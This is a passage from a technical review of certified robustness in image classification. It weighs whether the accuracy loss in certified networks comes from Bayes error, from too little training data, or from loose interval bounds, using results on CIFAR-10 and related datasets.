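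By Theorem 2, the Bayes error of D′ is at least as large as that of D. Blurring averages the class probabilities of nearby points. The largest of several averages is never more than the average of the largest values, so the most likely class cannot become more certain overall. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two overlapping crescents, blurring with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54 to 9.24 per cent. On Chan, another artificial dataset, the error rose from 5.39 to 9.66 per cent. The two errors can also be equal, for example when the classes are more than twice the radius apart, because their blurred versions then never overlap.

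Theorem 3 uses a stricter definition of robustness, under which every possible input in the ball must receive its own true label. An input with an uncertain label always counts as a failure, even if one class has a probability of 99 per cent. The minimum robust error is therefore at least the share of inputs with uncertain labels. A first corollary is that this error is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error for K classes, or 10/9 times for ten classes. A second also counts the inputs within a margin around the uncertain ones, because they fail too.

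These last results don't limit certified accuracy under the usual definition, which ignores the true labels of the neighbours. On the Moons dataset, a trained network had a certified accuracy of 84.24 per cent under that definition and almost zero under the strict one.

### The estimated ceiling on CIFAR-10

For the usual definition, Zhang and Sun derived a separate formula and computed a ceiling of 67.49 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The best published score had risen from 53.89 per cent in 2017 to SABR's 62.84 per cent in 2023. They found the ceiling consistent with this limited success, but also saw the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 as room for improvement.

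They had to estimate how the images of each class are distributed, so they used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability around each known image and adds up the bumps. This works well in two dimensions, but CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions and each class has only 5,000 training images, so the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

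Their separate estimates of the Bayes error before blurring also look too high. They put it between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. An error that large would keep clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 97 per cent, but standard networks have passed 99 per cent.

The formula counts the radius ε twice. It blurs the data, which moves inputs by up to ε, finds the best decision boundary for the blurred data, and then counts every blurred input within ε of that boundary as an error. Suppose one class is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and the other between 0.6 and 1, with a radius of 0.1. A classifier that splits the line at 0.5 is perfectly accurate and robust, yet the formula gives a minimum error of 6.25 per cent.

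Later results fit these doubts. Deterministic methods have moved closer to the ceiling without reaching it, and the highest score in the table above is AD-CERT's 65.08 per cent. Randomized smoothing has probably passed the ceiling. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) smoothed a classifier built from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. They certified 70.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This covers the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, which needs an ℓ2 radius of about 0.43.

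Chen and colleagues tested only 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, and they beat the ceiling by 3.2 points. But they certified a larger radius than the comparison needs, and their certified accuracy at 0.43 can only be the same or higher. Results from earlier smoothed classifiers are inconclusive. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues certified 81 per cent at a radius of 0.25, which is above the ceiling, and 63 per cent at 0.5, which is below it. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports a best score of 61.4 per cent at ℓ∞ 2/255.

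The figure of 67.49 per cent is therefore best read as a rough estimate that turned out too low. The limit from blurring remains valid, but nobody can calculate it for photographs without knowing how much the classes overlap.

### Allowing a few adversarial examples

The accuracy ceiling is higher under a weaker requirement called probabilistic robustness, which an input passes if the prediction changes on no more than a share κ of the ball around it, where κ is less than one half. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, proved that the best classifier under this rule gives each input the label predicted most often for its neighbours. They also proved that the ceiling rises as κ grows, and that every input that passes is still fully robust within some smaller ball.

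The ceiling is higher because the guarantee no longer covers the worst case. With κ = 0.01, an attacker who can search the ball may still find an adversarial example in the remaining 1 per cent. Such a score is useful where perturbations are random, but it isn't certified accuracy.

### How far apart the classes are

If images of different classes are far enough apart, the data don't force any loss of accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of ImageNet's classes, grouped into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "fish"). The table compares the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found with twice the usual attack radius, beyond which the balls around two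 images can't overlap. They also repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

| Data | Radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, real labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

With the real labels, every dataset passes. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, or about 54 brightness levels, while the radius of 0.031 is about 8 levels. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is similar, at 0.220. MNIST would pass even at the larger radius of 0.3.

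Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes always allow an accurate and robust classifier. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i) / r

and predict the class with the smallest value. An input of class y has a distance of zero to its own class, so its own value is 0 and every other value is at least 2. If a perturbation moves the input by less than r, no distance changes by as much as r, so each value changes by less than 1. The value for class y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the prediction can't change. Each fᵢ is also locally Lipschitz, with a constant of 1/r near the data.

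For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27/255. If all possible images of the ten classes were as far apart as the known ones, a classifier could reach 100 per cent clean and robust accuracy at more than three times the usual radius.

Yang and colleagues also showed that networks can represent such a classifier for the known images. They trained networks on the training and test images together, and the CIFAR-10 network reached 100.00 per cent accuracy on the test images and 99.99 per cent under attack. Because the training included the test images, the result shows only that the networks are flexible enough. The robust accuracy was also measured with attacks, and whether a certified network could match it depends on the quality of the bounds.

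### What the measured distances can prove

The theorem concerns every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that nearly identical images from different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

The paper's own experiment with random labels shows that these distances are weak evidence that a classifier can be accurate and robust on new images. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images with different random labels was 0.125, twice what the radius requires, because almost any two images are far apart in thousands of dimensions. The construction would therefore give a perfectly accurate and robust classifier for those 50,000 randomly labelled images. But random labels follow no pattern, so no classifier could predict them for new images more than 10 per cent of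 the time.

The example from Tsipras and colleagues would pass the test too. With 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1, two random inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. In a sample of 50,000, every pair would differ by that much, while the attack changes each feature by only 0.06. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the full distribution in that example is not separated, because normal distributions have no outer limit. But a finite sample doesn't show this, so the same kind of conflict could exist in CIFAR-10 even though its images are separated.

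Mislabelled images are a smaller problem. In SVHN, one image appears twice, once labelled as a one and once as a five, and no classifier can get both right. Yang and colleagues excluded three of the 73,257 training images before calculating the distance in the table. In Restricted ImageNet, they found three duplicated images labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy images. Conflicts this rare can't explain an accuracy loss of tens of points. The distance test doesn't detect a wrongly labelled image that has no near-copy, but such an image counts against standard and robust classifiers alike.

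*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* responds to the separation argument by citing a project in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed on more than a third of them. This is good evidence that some small images are ambiguous, but ambiguity in unaltered images limits the clean accuracy of every classifier. Ambiguity could explain why robust classifiers do worse only if small perturbations made many more images ambiguous, which the relabelling didn't test.

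### Human vision as evidence

People recognize a cat just as well after every colour value has changed by up to 8 levels, so human vision seems to be both accurate and robust. If so, the data can't be the main reason AD-CERT certifies only 35.84 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, and suggest that networks may gain the difference from fragile features that people ignore. On this view, human vision shows that a robust classifier can be about as accurate as a person, but the last few points of accuracy that standard networks gain may still be incompatible with robustness. Human robustness also can't be measured exactly, because an attack such as PGD needs the gradients of the system it attacks, and nobody can compute these for a person. Perturbations designed for networks rarely fool people, but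 this is weaker evidence of robustness than a worst-case search would provide.

Even so, human vision is better evidence than the distances between images, because people can label photographs they have never seen. Human vision suggests that most of the loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from something other than the data, though a loss of a few points may be unavoidable.

The training results of Yang and colleagues also support this view. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84 per cent of its training images correctly, and about 93 per cent under attack at a radius of 0.031. On test images the figures were 83.51 and 43.51 per cent. The network was both accurate and robust on its training images but much less so on new ones, which fits the argument in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that the amount of training data is especially important for robustness.

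## The view that there are too few training examples

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs, 50,000 training images may be too few for a network to learn it. The network would then lose accuracy because it failed to generalize, as Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network did. More data would reduce such a loss, but not one caused by overlapping classes.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

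Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples each goal needs when two equally common classes, −1 and +1, follow normal distributions. An input of class y has d features:

x = yθ + σ · noise

Here θ is an unknown list of d numbers, each about 1 in size. The noise is a separate standard normal value for each feature, scaled by σ.

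A simple learner sets its weights to w = yx using a single training example, and predicts class +1 whenever the weighted sum of a new input's features is positive. This sum favours the correct class by d on average, with a standard deviation of about σ²√d for large σ. The classifier is therefore right at least 99 per cent of the time if σ² is a small enough multiple of √d. With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the average margin is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 2,600, so fewer than one prediction in 10,000 is wrong.

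An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can lower the lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After training on one example, the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. At ε = 0.25, the attacker can lower the lead by about 10,200. This is more than the average lead, so robust accuracy falls below 50 per cent.

Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. While noise still dominates the weights, the attack lowers the lead by about 0.8εσd/√n. This is less than d only if

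n > 0.64 ε²σ²

One example is enough for clean accuracy even if σ² grows in proportion to √d. When σ² grows at that rate, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to ε²√d. With d = 10,000, four examples bring robust accuracy above 99 per cent. With d = 100 million and σ = 50, the learner needs more than 100.

Averaging is only one way to learn, so Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every possible method. Suppose that the entries of θ come from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a list z whose entries have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)). As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of class +1 are centred on z and those of class −1 on −z. An attacker who subtracts z from the first kind of input and adds it to the second makes the two look identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing.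 The attacker can do this as long as no entry of z is larger than ε. Since the largest of d normal values is about √(2 log d) times the typical size, robust learning fails while n is below roughly

ε²σ² / (2 log d)

For σ² proportional to √d, this matches the first result up to a constant and the factor log d.

The theorem gives a growth rate, so it can't be used to calculate how many photographs a network needs. The square root of the dimension is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, but the factor ε² and the unknown constants also affect the result. Schmidt and colleagues add that photographs may have less noise than their model, and that a learner with good prior assumptions about θ could need fewer examples. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that the growth with dimension disappears when a linear classifier can separate the classes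 by a margin sufficiently larger than the radius.

Robustness takes fewer examples on data such as MNIST, where rounding the pixels undoes most perturbations. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough to learn a robust classifier in a comparable model where every feature is −1 or 1 and the perturbation radius is below 1. An MNIST network needed far fewer images to become robust when they put a fixed thresholding layer in front of it. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

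They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

### A tiny feature and an arbitrary rule

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert proved that the gap can be exponential. In their "No Free Robustness" theorem, a learner receives n examples, each with d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features. The first d − 1 features are independent coin flips with values −1 and 1. A fixed Boolean function φ assigns a label, −1 or 1, to each of their 2^(d−1) combinations. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

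A classifier can get perfect clean accuracy from the sign of the last feature, which is always the label. A perfect robust classifier also exists. It rounds the large features to −1 or 1, which undoes any perturbation shorter than 1, and then applies φ. But the learner doesn't know φ, which could be any of the 2^(2^(d−1)) possible functions.

An attacker with a radius of δ can set the last feature to zero. The learner then has to predict φ from the large features alone. If a combination occurred in the training set, the learner may remember its label. If not, the label is equally likely to be −1 or 1, since nothing connects it to the labels of other combinations. With n examples, the learner has seen at most n of the 2^(d−1) combinations, so averaged over all functions φ

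robust error ≥ ½ · (1 − n/2^(d−1)) = ½ − n/2^d

The choice of d makes 2^d at least 128 times n, which limits any learner's robust accuracy to at most 50.8 per cent. For 50,000 examples, d is 23, and the training set covers at most 1.2 per cent of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. Robust accuracy of 99 per cent would require about 16 million random examples, and each additional feature would double that number. A learner that ignores the tiny feature for the sake of robustness also has a clean accuracy of only about 50 per cent, although a perfect classifier exists.

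Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples are always enough if the features lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is perfectly robust at an ℓ∞ radius of δ. Inputs from different classes are then at least 2δ apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is robust at radius δ/2 for every test input that has a training example within δ. To make this true for 99 per cent of test inputs, they divided the space into boxes with sides of δ and showed that

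n = 37 · (1/δ, rounded up)^d

examples suffice. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 8/255, this number has more than 4,600 digits.

The lower bound doesn't apply directly to photographs, because their labels are far from arbitrary. Similar photographs tend to show the same kind of object, and a good learner can use this. Still, the theorem proves that even when an accurate robust classifier exists and standard learning is easy, a realistic amount of data may not be enough to learn the robust classifier.

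### Certified accuracy and the size of the training set

To see whether photographs behave similarly, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes through smaller subsets, so every network was trained with the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Extra computation without extra data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

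Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggest that this rate holds only in the middle of an S-shaped curve. With very little data, the CIFAR-100 networks stayed close to chance and gained little from more images. On MNIST the curve flattened again as certified accuracy approached 100 per cent.

Prach and Lampert then looked for a counterpart to the tiny feature in real images. They used principal component analysis, which splits the images into directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 such directions. They kept some of these directions, removed the rest, and trained a standard network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the resulting images.

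| Directions kept | Share of variance | Standard network, clean test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Directions 513 to 3,072 contain only 2 per cent of the variance, yet a standard network reaches 85 per cent accuracy with them. A certified network can do no better than guess with them, because small perturbations can overwrite these weak signals. The fourth row is closest to the theorem because the network can use the strong directions to fit many training images robustly but generalizes poorly from them, while the weak directions generalize well but aren't robust.

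These directions can explain only a small part of the accuracy loss. In the table, the standard network still reaches 91 per cent without them, 3 points less than with all directions. A 1-Lipschitz network in the same study, with 61.7 per cent certified accuracy, had a clean accuracy of 76.8 per cent, about 17 points below the standard network. The rest of the loss must have another source, which could include fragile patterns within the first 512 directions.

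The networks were large enough to fit the training set. Prach and Lampert trained two 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes without the usual random cropping and flipping, using a loss that rewards wide margins. One of them, a fully connected network, reached almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius. This result doesn't show that the same networks could fit a much larger dataset, and it doesn't carry over to networks trained with interval bounds, which often fail to fit even their training images.

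### How correct training data can lower clean accuracy

Too little data can explain poor robustness, but it is less obvious why training for robustness should make a network less accurate on unaltered images. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that this can happen even when every added training example is correctly labeled and the true function is perfectly accurate and robust.

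Their simplest example is a linear model with three weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the learner always picks the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that fit its data. From the input (0, 0, 1) with the correct output 1, it learns (0, 0, 1). If it also receives the input (1, 1, 0) with the correct output 1, it splits that output equally between the first two weights and learns (½, ½, 1).

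The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second has gone from right to wrong. If the features are uncorrelated with a mean of zero, the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, then

error before = 1 · 1² + 9 · 0² = 1

error after = 1 · (½)² + 9 · (½)² = 2.5

Adding the correct example more than doubled the average squared error because it made the learner wrong about the feature that varies most. One more correct example, such as (1, −1, 0), would determine all three weights and bring the error to zero. In adversarial training, the perturbed images act like the first added example. They give the network information about the area close to each training image, but its predictions elsewhere can get worse.

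If this happens in real networks, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10 when they compared adversarially trained and standard networks on subsets of different sizes. They suggest that the gap could disappear with infinite data, but with the full 50,000 images it was still 7.9 points for a radius of 8/255.

The extra training examples don't need human labels. In robust self-training, a standard network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains for robustness on these and the original labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the loss of accuracy for linear regression with no noise in the outputs and unlimited unlabelled data. Under these conditions, the robust model's ordinary error is never larger than the standard model's, and its error under attack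 equals its ordinary error.

On CIFAR-10 they added 500,000 unlabelled images. Accuracy under attack is at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The extra images raised both scores of the adversarially trained network. They also helped the standard network a little, so a fair comparison gives them to both networks. The gap in clean accuracy then fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points. For small radii, robust self-training gave higher clean accuracy than standard training without the extra images.

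*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports substantial gains in robust accuracy from the same technique, including for certified smoothed classifiers. On SVHN, removing the labels from part of the training set did little harm, so the images seem to matter more than their human labels. Salman and colleagues used the same 500,000 images to train their smoothed classifiers.

### Images from generative models

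Most recent work on deterministic certificates has used generated images instead of new photographs. Altstidl and colleagues trained four kinds of certified network with and without images from a diffusion model that had seen only the CIFAR training set. Each pass through the data still used 50,000 images, but 70 per cent of them were generated. The table gives their results and those of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson for a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters. The network is the same within each row.

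| Data and radius | Network | Clean, real only | Clean, with generated | Certified, real only | Certified, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance network | 57.19 | 62.02 | 34.00 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet with dropout | 53.38 | 53.29 | 39.72 | 41.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet without dropout | 54.81 | 54.75 | 36.50 | 41.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | LOT | 76.62 | 81.42 | 64.39 | 69.05 |
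| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | LiResNet | 79.33 | 80.28 | 65.21 | 68.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 36/255 | LOT | 46.60 | 50.68 | 32.92 | 36.56 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.4 | 62.1 | 44.1 | 51.2 |

Certified accuracy rose in every row, by between 1.6 and 7.1 points. Clean accuracy rose by up to 5 points, but didn't rise for SortNet. Generated images therefore recover a modest part of the accuracy loss.

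Altstidl and colleagues found that networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy gained more from generated images. For example, SortNet uses dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random neurons during training. Without dropout, SortNet's gap rose from about 4 to 13 points, and its certified accuracy with real images fell. With generated images, SortNet did better without dropout than with it. This supports the view that the networks had too little data.

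These gains also show that the networks trained on real images hadn't reached a strict limit set by the data. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning method, including training a diffusion model on 50,000 images and then a classifier on its output. Altstidl and colleagues added no new photographs in the second step. The diffusion model extracted something from the original images that direct training had missed.

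### Are generated images just easier?

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues argue instead that 1-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity and use much of it to memorize outliers and images close to the decision boundary. Generated images are easier to classify on average, since training accuracy rises faster on them. Adding them to the training set lowers the share of hard images, so the network can use more of its capacity to learn a boundary with wide margins.

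They trained the same network with different mixtures and measured certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |
| One real to one generated | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| One real to three generated | 78.1 | 50.1 |

Training on generated images alone worked better than training on real images alone, but there were about a million generated images and only 50,000 real ones. The result could therefore come from the number of generated images as well as how easy they are. A better test would compare equal numbers of both. The drop from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent when the real images are left out also shows that the network still learns something from the harder images.

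A larger network trained on real images should do better if capacity is the problem, but overfit if data are. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters and trained it on CIFAR-10 without generated images, certified accuracy rose by 2 points at 36/255 but fell from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent at 108/255. They attribute such declines to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images and less so on new ones. With generated images, the larger model reached 54.9 per cent at 108/255.

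Robust overfitting can also appear within a single training run, when robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines. Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy at the end of training was never more than half a percentage point below its peak. Certified networks can thus have a large accuracy gap between training and test images without getting noticeably worse on test images as training continues.

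Each explanation is probably right for some networks. Hu, Leino and colleagues reported that their network could not even overfit CIFAR-10, and adding layers improved it. Prach and Lampert's networks and the larger LipNeXt could fit their training images well, so a shortage of data is the more likely limit for them.

### Where the gains flatten

For a network of fixed size, most of the benefit comes from the first million generated images. LOT's certified accuracy was 68.93 per cent with one million, 69.05 with five million and 69.03 with ten million. Altstidl and colleagues found that one million images closed most of the gap between training and test accuracy. Accuracy also levelled off as the share of generated images in each pass increased. Clean accuracy did so when generated images made up about 60 per cent of the pass, and certified accuracy when they made up about 70 per cent.

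Generated images also raise certified accuracy less than the results on subsets would suggest. Going from 50,000 to about a million images is more than four doublings, which at 5 points each would add over 20 points. LOT gained less than 5 points and LipNeXt gained 6. Prach and Lampert saw the same slowdown when they trained 1-Lipschitz networks on up to a million generated images without making the networks larger, but their estimates for randomized smoothing kept improving.

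Larger networks can use more data, but the computation required rises steeply. Brau and colleagues cite 74 per cent accuracy under attack as the best CIFAR-10 result for adversarial training. Reaching it took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted to such networks levels off at about 90 per cent, and reaching that accuracy would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

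## The view that loose bounds cause the loss

Networks trained with interval bounds often struggle to fit their training data, and more data cannot help a network that fails to do so. The third explanation is that loose bounds cause this difficulty. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish two harmful effects of a loose bound. At test time, it leaves some robust images without a certificate, which lowers certified accuracy but not clean accuracy. In training, it penalizes the network for errors that no real perturbation can cause, and reducing this penalty may remove useful features. This second effect, called over-regularization, can lower clean accuracy too.

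### How intervals lose cancellation

Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, a and b, that both compute x + 2. The output is

f = 1 − (a − b)

Since a and b are always equal, f is always 1. If x is 0 and a perturbation can change it by up to 0.6, IBP gives each neuron the interval from 1.4 to 2.6. Its bounds on a − b must cover the case where a = 2.6 and b = 1.4, and the reverse, so they are −1.2 and 1.2, and the bounds on f are −0.2 and 2.2. If a positive score means the correct class, the proof fails because the lower bound is negative, even though no perturbation changes f.

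The combination that breaks the proof would need x to be 0.6 and −0.6 at once. IBP can't rule it out because it treats a and b as unrelated.

Training on this bound shrinks the weights. If a and b enter the output with weights −w and w, the lower limit at radius r is 1 − 2wr. At a radius of 0.6, reducing w from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit from −0.2 to 0.4. The smaller weights do no harm here, since the two terms cancel anyway. But if b responded to slightly different patterns from a, and a − b helped to tell two classes apart, smaller weights would weaken a useful feature, even if perturbations could hardly change a − b.

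### Tightness and the signs of the weights

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured this effect with a ratio called tightness:

tightness = width of the smallest box around the real outputs / width of the IBP box

IBP is exact at a tightness of 1, and its box is far too wide when the tightness is near 0. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the half-width of the smallest box is computed from |W₂W₁| and that of the IBP box from |W₂||W₁|. Positive and negative terms can cancel in |W₂W₁| because the matrices are multiplied before the absolute values are taken. In the example above, |W₂W₁| is |−1 + 1| = 0 and |W₂||W₁| is 1 + 1 = 2, so the tightness is 0.

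The two results agree on every box only if, for each input and each output, all the paths through the hidden neurons have the same sign. If no weight is zero, every output must then respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs or the opposite pattern. For example, if one output rises with both of two inputs, another can't rise with one and fall with the other. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can vary independently, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. A network can avoid this restriction by using zero weights so that separate neurons handle separate inputs, but it must be wide.

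Random starting weights are far from this condition. For two linear layers with 500 hidden neurons between them, the ratio of the average widths is about 0.056. The ratio falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of hidden neurons, and it falls exponentially with depth. For six such layers it is at most 0.056³, so the IBP box is more than 5,000 times too wide. IBP training has to undo this by changing the weights.

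### Evidence of over-regularization

Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. For ReLU networks they measured tightness in a very small box around each image. COLT uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. The accuracies of these two methods come from earlier publications.

| ℓ∞ radius | Training | Clean | Certified | Tightness |
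|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 81.2 | – | 0.001 |
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.009 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.033 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.182 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.803 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 69.3 | – | 0.007 |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.7 | 26.7 | 0.057 |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.4 | 27.9 | 0.124 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 48.2 | 31.2 | 0.950 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 42.2 | 31.0 | 0.977 |

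At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the tightest network has both the lowest clean accuracy and the lowest certified accuracy. At 8/255, however, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy. The table also contains evidence that interval bounds don't cause all of the loss, since clean accuracy falls by 17.6 points between adversarial training and COLT at 8/255 while tightness barely changes.

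These methods differ in more than tightness, so an experiment that changes one setting of SABR is better evidence. This setting, λ, is the size of SABR's small box as a fraction of the full ball. SABR is the same as IBP at λ = 1 and adversarial training at λ = 0. When Mao and colleagues lowered λ on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached 0.4 and tightness fell below 0.5. At higher λ, the network was tighter than it needed to be, which reduced both accuracies.

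The worked example shows why a smaller box helps. With λ = 0.2, the half-width shrinks from 0.6 to 0.12. Even for a box at the edge of the ball, centered at x = 0.48, the bounds on f are 0.76 and 1.24. The score is clearly positive, so the loss puts much less pressure on the weights. But the training loss no longer covers the whole ball, so a verifier has to compute the certificates after training.

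In the ℓ∞ table of published results, SABR beats the 2021 IBP network at 2/255 by 12 points of clean accuracy and 10 of certified accuracy. Over-regularization therefore probably explains much of what plain IBP training loses at small radii. At 8/255, SABR gains only 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 of certified accuracy. These small gains don't rule out the bounds as a cause of the loss, because the SABR network in the tightness comparison had a tightness of 0.95 at this radius, so its training constrained the weights almost as much as IBP did.

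### Depth, width and underfitting

A constraint that stops a network from fitting its training data should lower its accuracy on the training images. Mao and colleagues used IBP at 2/255 to train networks with 3 to 13 layers, then measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. The share rose up to seven layers and then fell, even though a deeper network has more capacity and should fit at least as well as a shallower one. This peak may be why CNN7 became the standard network in the field. They attribute the fall to the much looser bounds that deeper networks start with, which require stronger regularization to compensate. The measure is imperfect, since IBP can fail to certify an image that the network fits well, but a lack of data can't easily explain why extra layers would worsen the fit.

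Widening the seven-layer network helped more. The share of certified training images kept rising up to 16 times the usual width, though by less and less. Narrow layers can widen boxes even when they lose no information. Suppose that all the images lie in a random 100-dimensional subspace of a much larger space, and a linear network compresses them to 100 numbers and then restores them exactly. The IBP output box is still about 64 times wider than the input box, and even the smallest possible output box is about 8 times wider.

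Widening the network helped only a little on test images. At 2/255, doubling CNN7's width raised SABR's clean accuracy from 79.24 to 79.89 per cent and its certified accuracy from 62.84 to 63.28 per cent. IBP-R gained about 2 points of clean accuracy and 1 point of certified accuracy. Plain IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 34.17 to 33.98 per cent.

### Why tighter bounds haven't solved the problem

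Training with tighter bounds does not always improve accuracy, which suggests that looseness is not the only problem. CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds for the output, had 4.7 points more clean accuracy than IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255 but 2.7 points less at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best results in 2026 still come from methods based on IBP.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) points to an explanation that Jovanović and colleagues found a year earlier. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it needs a bound that changes continuously with the weights and isn't too sensitive to them. Among the common bounds, only IBP has both properties. For example, a popular linear relaxation bounds an undecided ReLU from below with one of two lines, depending on the neuron's limits, so a tiny change in the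 weights can switch the line and make the bound jump. Tighter bounds constrain the network less but are harder to optimize, and current results don't show how much accuracy they would recover if training could use them well.

### What interval analysis can't prove

Several theorems address the more basic question of whether a suitable network exists. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* proves two negative results, both for points on a line.

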